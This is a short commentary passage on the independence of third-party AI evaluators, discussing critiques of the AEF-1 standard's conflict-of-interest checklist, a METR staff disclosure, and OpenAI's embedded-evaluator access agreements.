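In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, gives evaluators a right to publish but doesn't remove their fear of losing future work. He also objects that its checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job there. One member of METR's team was in talks about a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosure, but someone who read only the checklist would see "No". This gap in the checklist is easy to fix.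 The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Protecting access is harder while it remains voluntary. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that. He still welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. A developer could offer a stronger guarantee by signing a multi-year agreement and giving up the right to end it because of a critical report.
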